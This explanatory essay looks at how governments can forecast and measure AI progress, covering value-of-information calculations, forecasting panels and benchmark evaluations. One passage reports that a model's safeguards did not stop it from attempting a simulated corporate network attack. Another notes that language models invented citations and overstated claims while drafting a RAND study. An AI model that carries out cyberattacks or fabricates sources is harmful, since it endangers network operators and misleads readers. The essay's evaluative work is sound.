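# Forecasting and measuring AI progress for governments: which investments would help most

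## What governments need to know about AI progress, and who tells them now

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Measuring it means finding out what current systems can do, who uses them and what has changed as a result. Both matter to governments, which write safety rules, license exports, set budgets and plan for unemployment based on assumptions about how fast AI will advance. If a capability arrives two years earlier than they assumed, a rule may come into force after the harm it was meant to prevent.

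Officials know they are short of evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which has over 100 contributing experts, reviews the science at the request of the nations that met at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may expose people to harm if they act slowly, but may act badly if they don't understand the technology. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, judged policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the pace of one fast-moving part of the problem, the use of AI systems to do AI research.

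Information is decision-relevant if it could change which option a decisionmaker chooses and arrives in time to do so. Which information is relevant therefore depends on the decision, and more facts about AI would not necessarily help.

### Four decisions

An official who may have to restrict a model under safety rules must know before its public release whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping design a pathogen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US policy research organisation RAND, points out that a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it.

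Governments can have very little time to assess a model before its release becomes irreversible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; once they are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. The British and American governments' testing bodies published their joint results, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it is uncertain how well the model would do against a real one.

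Officials had four days between that assessment and the planned release of the weights. That is enough time to warn the people who run networks but far too little to draft a law, so whoever writes the rules also needs some idea of what models will be able to do a year or two later.

Export controls on chips take years to have their effect. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and an official reviewing the restrictions would want to know how far Chinese models trail American ones, how much of the gap is due to the shortage of chips, and how tighter or looser rules would change it. Even the current gap is hard to measure. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, while the developer's own figures implied about two. CAISI estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task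 from the record of successes and failures, then compared the Chinese and American models' scores over time. Its estimate is the better one because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, whereas DeepSeek picked the tests it reported. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls.

In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances that had put American policy at a crossroads. By November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls. An official could follow all of this closely and still not know whether to tighten the controls, because none of these figures isolates their effect. Sarma and colleagues make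 the general point that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to show a decisionmaker whether a particular action would change that chance. The official lacks a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if the government adopts a particular policy.

To help displaced workers, governments need to know which jobs are disappearing, where, whether AI is the reason, and what happens to the people who held them. US statistics cover this poorly. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in July, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained that labour statistics do not show how tasks are changing or how workers move because of AI. A bill that he and the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper support would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor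 in a mass layoff. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank told the senators that cause is difficult to establish because young people in the most exposed fields are affected more by slower hiring than by layoffs, and some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. She wanted the wage records that employers already file to include occupations, and firms' survey answers about AI to be linked to data on their actual hiring and pay.

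Some of the information governments need already exists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sort occupations by exposure to AI, though an exposed job won't necessarily be lost. Monroe's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) maps the federal surveys relevant to AI.

How far ahead the labour official must see depends on the kind of help. Sarma and colleagues think that economic adjustment can mostly respond to effects that have already shown up in the data. They make a large exception for retraining capacity, portable benefits and the fiscal room for more generous unemployment insurance. Governments have to build these before the layoffs come, because they take years of legislative and administrative work. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for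 dislocation* goes further and argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify delay.

Sarma and colleagues want support for research, infrastructure and talent to continue whatever anyone believes about the timing of AI progress, because research programmes take years to mature and training scientists takes longer. That seems right for the overall level of spending, but less so for how it is divided. A funder choosing between quick projects and slow ones is betting on the pace of AI, knowingly or not. A five-year programme on making AI systems safe is worth much less if the systems in question arrive in year two. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines, many of the investments they recommend would not mature soon enough to matter.

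### Capability, use and social effect

Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from treating three events as one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

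The intervals between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but opening an account is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm. Nobody has good grounds for saying which precedent AI will follow.

An official therefore has to know which of these events a forecast is about. A rule on pathogens depends on capability, and unemployment insurance depends on social effect. It is harder to say which event matters most for export controls. The usual measure is the gap in capability, in months, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their whole economy over those that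 pioneered it. If Ding is right, officials need to track how widely AI is used across China's economy, not just how capable the best Chinese model is.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that anyone can check needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding what happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

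A single score of 0.64 does not show that the forecaster was wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen one time in five. This is why evaluators also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Measuring it takes a long list of questions. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If two out of ten possible events occur, someone who gave 20% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16. Someone who gave 90% to the two that occurred and 10% to the rest averages a better 0.01. Only the second forecaster could have helped an official decide what to prepare for.

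Three other terms recur in this subject. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Compute is the processing used to train or run those systems, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from selected experts and combining them. Its results can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though one might expect the second to follow the first closely.

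### The present suppliers

A handful of organisations produce most of the public information:

- The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). One round, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.
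- Metaculus is a website that collects probabilities from a large number of forecasters and combines them.
- Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks compute, hardware and training costs, and runs benchmarks.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures time horizons: the length of task, by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.
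- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing body. Its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, allow it to test models before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes.
- AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models and does research for the British government.
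- The AI companies publish test results for their own models, and they alone see how much of their research AI now does.

These suppliers depend on one another, and their information quickly goes out of date. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours at the time, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

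The sources also disagree on the question that matters most, which is whether AI's growing part in AI research has sped up progress in general. IFP compared the evidence and found that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An official who has both results has no obvious way to choose between them, beyond noting that one comes from the company that sells the models.

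### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues call the whole forecasting infrastructure immature. They mainly criticize forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. These forecasts have no track record because AGI has not yet arrived. Forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-defined questions may not be well calibrated on AGI.

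Benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, which means that the leading models all score too similarly to compare. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and later models clustered in the high 80s. No one outside the AI companies has a continuous view of what models can do. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year.

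The last gap is in checking the models that forecasters use, some of which have shaped expectations in government and industry for years. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), estimates when there will be enough compute to match a benchmark based on the human brain. Critics have examined its assumptions carefully, but independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of such models, look for coding errors or vary the inputs, as they would with climate models.

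The diagnosis comes from people with a stake in the remedy, because RAND evaluates AI systems itself and is on their list of organisations that funders should help to expand. Language models largely drafted the paper, and the researchers checked it. It synthesises published work and adds no new measurements, but the gaps it names are easy to confirm. The researchers rate trends in compute and capital investment as robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. This is a problem for governments because the robust signals describe inputs to AI development, while all four decisions depend on the results.

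There are five positions on what governments should fund in response, and choosing among them requires a way to judge how much a piece of information is worth. The first is to fund forecasting tournaments and expert panels, which would build up the missing record of resolved questions. The second is to fund independent tests of what AI systems can do. The third is to collect better data on computing power, investment and use, and the fourth is to have AI companies disclose what they can see from the inside. People who hold the fifth doubt that any of this information will be accurate or early enough, and would rather spend on preparations that don't rely on a forecast.

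## How to judge what a piece of information is worth

A forecasting panel, a laboratory test and a survey of employers produce very different things, but a government can compare them by asking how much better its decisions would turn out with each. The measure is the value of information: the expected gain from deciding after receiving a piece of information instead of before. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. When options differ in what they cost, the formula is:

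Value of information = (lowest expected cost when choosing now) − (average, over the possible answers, of the lowest expected cost after each answer)

The expected value of a piece of information is min E[C(a)] − E[min E[C(a) | s]], where C(a) is the cost of option a, s is the answer, each minimum runs over the options, and the outer average runs over the answers. A decisionmaker who has the information can pick a different option for each answer instead of one option for all cases. Before subtracting what the information costs, its value is never below zero, because a decisionmaker can always ignore an answer and do what they would have done anyway.

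### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will acquire some dangerous capability within two years. If they do and the country is unprepared, the damage will be $10 billion. Preparing costs $4 billion and prevents all of the damage. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion, which is less than the cost of preparing, so the official waits.

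If the official could find out for certain whether the capability is coming, they would prepare only in the 30% of cases where it is, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, and no source that bears only on whether the capability will arrive can be worth more.

Real tests make mistakes. Take one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the capability is coming, and an official who prepares after a positive result and waits after a negative one:

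| What happens | Probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives, test positive | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Capability arrives, test negative | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |
| No capability, test positive | 0.14 | 4 | 0.56 |
| No capability, test negative | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2.12, so the test is worth 0.88, about half as much as certainty. A test that is right with probability q is worth 4.6q − 2.8 to this official, which falls to zero when q is about 61%. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to them, because a positive result would raise their probability only to 39%, and they would still wait.

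They would still wait because the choice changes only at 40%, where the expected damage equals the cost of preparing. A forecast that moves the probability from 30% to 35% is therefore worth nothing to this official, even if 35% is more accurate. But if preparing cost another department 3.2, that department would switch at 32%, and the same forecast would save it 0.3. This is a good reason to publish general forecasts, which reach many people with different thresholds. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting methods, argues that even modest gains in information, confined to a planning horizon of one to five years, would have a massive expected value in lives saved. With stakes that high, this may well be true, provided that the gains change somebody's decision.

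Information is worth most to people who are close to undecided. If the official started at 40%, perfect information would be worth 2.4, compared with 0.3 at 5% and 0.4 at 90%. A weakness of the measure is that it relies on the official's starting beliefs, so an official who is confident and wrong will see little reason to pay for the test that would correct them.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. If preparations take eighteen months, a warning that comes a year before the capability is too late to be worth anything, however accurate it is. A perfect answer is worth 1.8 if it is sure to arrive in time, but only 0.9 if it has an even chance of doing so, which is almost the same as the 80% test that always arrives in time. All of the 1.8 comes from the cases in which the capability does arrive, so a source that is prompt in quiet years but late in eventful ones is worth little.

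Preparing early without the information is not a safe way out of the evidence dilemma. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that early action can entrench measures that do not work, so the 4 in the example ought to include the harm of being stuck with a bad rule.

### Conditional forecasts

The example also assumed that preparing removes the whole loss. If it removes only half, preparing costs 4 and still leaves a loss of 5 if the capability arrives. The official should then not switch to preparing until the probability reaches 80%, and perfect information about the capability is worth only 0.3. In this case, the official may gain more from learning which measures work than from learning when the capability will arrive.

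Conditional forecasts are meant to help with this. For the chip controls, forecasters would estimate the gap between Chinese and American models twice, once assuming the United States tightens its rules and once assuming it does not. Sarma and colleagues want more such forecasts, including for investment and diplomatic choices.

Forecasts of what will happen under each of two policies don't necessarily show the effect of choosing one over the other. If the US government tends to tighten export controls when Chinese companies are catching up, forecasters may rightly predict a smaller gap if it tightens them than if it doesn't, even if the controls themselves widen the gap. An official who took the difference between the forecasts as the policy's effect would wrongly conclude that the controls narrow the gap. Only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored, because the government will adopt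 only one of the policies.

Conditional forecasts can also help find which questions are worth asking. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that might happen by an earlier date, often 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate a lot. The person chose the best one, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and went on to a later date. The answers form a tree in which each branch is an event that changes the probability of extinction.

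The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each of a smaller set. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues used these numbers to calculate how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would be expected to remove. They measured uncertainty as entropy, a standard measure that is zero when someone is sure and highest at 50%. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 10% and thinks that an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 30%. For the numbers to be consistent, the probability must fall to 5% if the event does not happen. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 14% of the person's uncertainty on average. If the event would make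 extinction certain but had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, learning the answer would remove less than 1% on average. The measure therefore favours events that would change the person's estimate a lot and are reasonably likely.

On this measure, 9 of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison beat all ten popular questions taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of these asked whether AI systems in some country would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet. If that happened, the superforecasters would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction about thirteenfold, and the experts would roughly double theirs.

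That result is encouraging for a first attempt, but fragile. Eight people supplied the ratings, and their average probability of extinction was 0.25%. Many of the top questions ranked higher because of a single respondent's high rating, and for every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. The quick first round also predicted the experts' later ratings badly. A question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' 2030 questions. People also may not change their minds as they expect to, and nobody can check this until the first questions resolve in 2030. Anyone can now make the same kind of forecast in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series that pairs extinction with four of the most informative events.

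A bigger concern for governments is that McCaslin and colleagues use "value of information" to mean how much an answer changes beliefs, whereas the formula above measures how much it improves a choice. The two can differ greatly. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. People would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction from a yes, but an official who waited for it would be too late to prevent those deaths. (Even this question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.) The researchers see finding good questions as a first step, after which forecasters would estimate which policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost. Those estimates are closer to what an official needs.

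Looking for questions that would change minds can still save money by showing which measurements would not change them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The forecasts implied that most existing AI benchmarks would saturate within a few years, and people who disagreed about AI's impact were not divided over progress on those benchmarks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve also had no clear relation to views on long-term risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

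More scores on the same benchmarks, however accurate and prompt, could thus have left the disagreement unresolved. In late 2023 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for new benchmarks because it thought existing ones could not settle the crucial debates. It wanted tests of AI agents (systems that carry out open-ended tasks with tools such as a web browser) that would bring researchers with opposing views closer to agreement. It also funded the work on conditional trees. Ordinary benchmarks are still useful, because an official deciding whether to restrict a particular model needs to know what that model can do, regardless of what anyone believes about 2100.

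### Two earlier rankings

Researchers have twice tried to rank the sources of information about AI progress more broadly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. Fifteen of the 32 invited experts took part: five academics, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. Their answers produced a list of research questions and forecasting methods, which 12 of the experts rated from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

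The participants rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decisionmakers (4.54) and which questions matter for practical, near-term decisions (4.48). Among methods, they preferred combinations of statistics and human judgement (4.52) and thought well of simply extending past trends (4.07). They gave lower scores to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes (3.18), and forecasting tournaments (2.99). They considered the effectiveness of long-term forecasting important, but gave research on it the lowest feasibility score of any question (2.13).

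Tournaments scored low even though five of the fifteen participants had helped to build forecasting platforms. But only eight people rated tournaments, and their answers varied widely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves doubted the low scores for human judgement. They noted that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for research on superforecasters, had come to see value in expert opinion about AI after years of criticising expert judgement in other fields. Wording also affected the results. Participants liked the idea of combining measurements to compare AI systems with humans, yet gave one of the two lowest importance scores to developing a discipline that would do much the same. A copying error left out the question of which forecasting targets matter most. The scores are a reasonable guide to what a few specialists wanted to study in 2020, before ChatGPT, but a poor basis for dividing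 a budget now.

RAND's 2026 table of signals is closer to what officials use. Sarma and colleagues rate compute and investment trends as robust and specific AGI dates as weak. They also give a high rating to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it), and a low rating to forecasts of economic impact.

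These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, and Sarma and colleagues state that the ratings do not measure how accurately it predicts particular dates. The signals may also be less independent than they are rated, because, as the researchers point out, optimistic forecasts attract funding, and forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors run in the same direction. If so, rising investment and earlier forecasts are partly one signal counted twice. The ratings are also one team's judgement, which is a stronger reason for caution than the use of language models to draft the study. The models invented some citations and overstated some claims, but the researchers checked every reference.

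Reliable information may also have no effect on a decision. An official could learn with certainty that companies are using four times as much compute as last year, raise their estimate of the probability of a dangerous capability from 30% to 35%, and still wait. A less reliable test of the capability itself could be worth more if its result could raise that estimate above 61%, the point at which the official would act.

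A track record is important in both rankings. Validation was the Delphi participants' top priority in 2020, and six years later Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues are more favorable to tournaments than the Delphi participants were, and would support them for intermediate milestones on the way to AGI.

### Cost, delay and who will act

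Neither ranking includes costs. The Delphi participants' feasibility scores come closest, but a feasible project can still be expensive. Building the conditional trees took more than twenty interviews and a team of question writers, and McCaslin and colleagues would reserve the full process for especially valuable topics with a lot of research funding.

Rating each source separately also hides how much their information overlaps. In the worked example, one 80% accurate test is worth 0.88. Adding a second, equally accurate test with independent errors raises the total only to 1.04, because when the two disagree, the official's estimate returns to 30% and the official waits. A government that already has a good test might do better to spend its next dollar on a different question, such as whether its preparations would work.

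Which source is the better buy can depend on whether its answer arrives in time and whether officials act on it. Suppose a forecasting panel would be right 70% of the time and always report promptly, while the 80% test has a 50% chance of finishing before the last date for preparing. The panel is worth 0.42 and the test 0.44. If the panel costs 0.01 and the test 0.1, the panel is the better buy. Now suppose the official would always act on a test result but would act on the panel's answer only half the time, because a probability from a group of strangers is easy to set aside. The panel's value drops to 0.21, and the test is the better buy again.

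Whether anyone acts on information depends partly on who receives it. Sarma and colleagues note that two decisionmakers who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently because they have different aims, powers and tolerance for risk. A warning about a model's ability to help design pathogens is worth much more to an official who can delay the model's release than to one who can only write to the company.

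## The case for forecasting tournaments and expert panels

An official who decides to wait is acting on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. Supporters of forecasting tournaments and expert panels want governments to get these forecasts openly, as dated probabilities from people chosen for the job. They argue that no other source can deal with the full range of questions officials have. A laboratory test describes a model that already exists, and data on computing power describe what companies have bought. Somebody still has to combine such evidence into the probability that a dangerous capability will be widely available by next summer. (AI systems may now do this about as well as the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.)

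Forecasters can also address political questions that no dataset covers. In *Forecasted Questions*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would introduce new export controls or restrictions aimed explicitly at frontier AI development by the end of July 2026. In December 2025, the forecasters' consensus was an 11% chance.

Officials can also check that 11% later, whereas an adviser who calls the same event "plausible" can never be proved wrong. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, notes that words like "plausible" and "likely" suggest very different probabilities to different people. Over time, officials can use forecasters' scores to judge whom to believe. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and they stayed accurate for several years, as Murphy,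 Rosenberg and colleagues note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts also generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. AI may be a special problem, because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

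### From a question to a score

Forecasters need to know exactly what would count as a yes. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count because the models had already been released. The institute applied its rule correctly, but an official who wanted to know how soon governments would intervene might reasonably think that one just had.

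The data behind a question can change as well. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast that 18% of American work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The survey gave them a starting figure of 2%, from a study whose later version implied about 4.1%. The experts thought they were predicting a ninefold rise, but from the revised figure it was a little over fourfold. Murphy and colleagues had to drop another question, about AI in school lessons, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

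For a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives a probability. For a quantity, LEAP usually asks for three estimates: a low one that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one that it has a 50% chance of exceeding, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

The organisers then need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports r. The expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when r = p, so reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. Similarly, the rule for quantities penalises the low estimate three times as heavily per point when the outcome falls below it as when the outcome lands above it. The expected penalty is smallest when the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below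 the estimate. Large prizes for the top few scorers can weaken these incentives, because an extreme forecast may improve someone's chance of finishing first while worsening their expected score.

There are several ways to combine the answers. Suppose five people put the probability of an event at 30%, 65%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and the two who gave the highest probabilities have the best records.

| Method | Group forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
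|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Median | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average, counting the two best records twice | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| The same average, pushed away from 50% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The one doubter pulls the average down to 70% but has much less effect on the median. The last row accounts for the fact that each person has seen only some of the evidence and hedges for the rest. If they have seen different parts of it, the group has more evidence than its average forecast reflects, so its forecast should be more confident. A simple way to adjust it is to square the odds, which turns 3 to 1 (75%) into 9 to 1 (90%).

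Squaring the odds improves the expected score only if the events to which this group gives 75% happen more than 82.5% of the time. Checking that requires a record of resolved questions, as does deciding whose answer to count twice. LEAP reports the median, which needs no such record and, as Murphy and colleagues note, performs quite well in many settings.

### Letting forecasters compare reasons

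In an ordinary survey, people answer once and alone. The Delphi technique lets participants revise their answers and, in its original form, aims for consensus. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the discussion but does not aim for consensus. Its advantage over Delphi is that participants who still disagree do not have to feign agreement. Participants study the question, make a first estimate, compare reasons and estimate again, and the organisers combine the final answers.

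*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* applied the protocol to an important question for security planning: if American developers build an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by 2035, will the US government lead the project that builds the first one? A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met for three hours. They received data on 35 past American innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. The government had led 23% of past AI developments but 78% of megaprojects, so forecasts based on the historical record alone could vary widely depending on which cases one thought comparable.

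The participants' average was 34%, with the experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. They considered a government-led consortium the most likely form, at 14%, and gave nationalisation only 4%. The average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%. Discussion made little difference, as participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The workshop left the question open, but it broke a vague possibility into parts that an official could plan for separately.

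LEAP participants don't discuss their forecasts with each other, because debate did little to resolve disagreements in the institute's 2022 tournament. They write down their reasons and can compare their forecasts with other people's once the results are out. The lack of discussion also keeps their forecasts somewhat independent, although everyone sees the same background data, which may push their errors in the same direction.

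### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with a survey of five or six questions roughly every month. In its first three waves, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The panel is meant to include the kinds of people governments already consult. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 54 of the economists were professors.

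The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation over three waves. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey, with extra prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. If everyone answered every survey, the basic payments would total about $870,000 a year. Staff and prizes add to that, but a government could fund a similar panel with a very small part of its AI spending.

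Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the main recruitment lists took part, so they may differ from those who did not. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups and found that the overall results hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring, although weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

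The four professions also gave similar forecasts. Experts within each profession disagreed much more, and across all the questions on quantities, this disagreement accounted for about as much of the total variation as individual experts' own uncertainty did. On work hours, a quarter of experts had a middle estimate of 9% or less for 2030, and another quarter had one above 30%. An official who consults two or three eminent people could easily hear only one end of this range, which supporters of panels consider one of the best arguments for using them.

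LEAP asks the same people repeatedly, so it can show when opinion changes. In the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, participants were asked again a question from the first wave about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, but changes in who answered cannot explain them.

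The same wave included forecasts of AGI under a demanding definition. A commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters estimated when a majority of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

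Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the date by which it is as likely as not moves to the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% overall. (These overall figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.) For someone planning in the 2030s, the 20% chance by 2039 may matter more than the headline year.

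Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date and nearly two decades before their own date for AGI. They evidently consider outperforming professionals in every office job much harder than doing a day's programming.

### What economists expect

A panel can also separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its consequences. To do this, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The researchers contacted people to let them correct inconsistent answers, such as probabilities that did not add up to 100%.

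Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Participants then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn.

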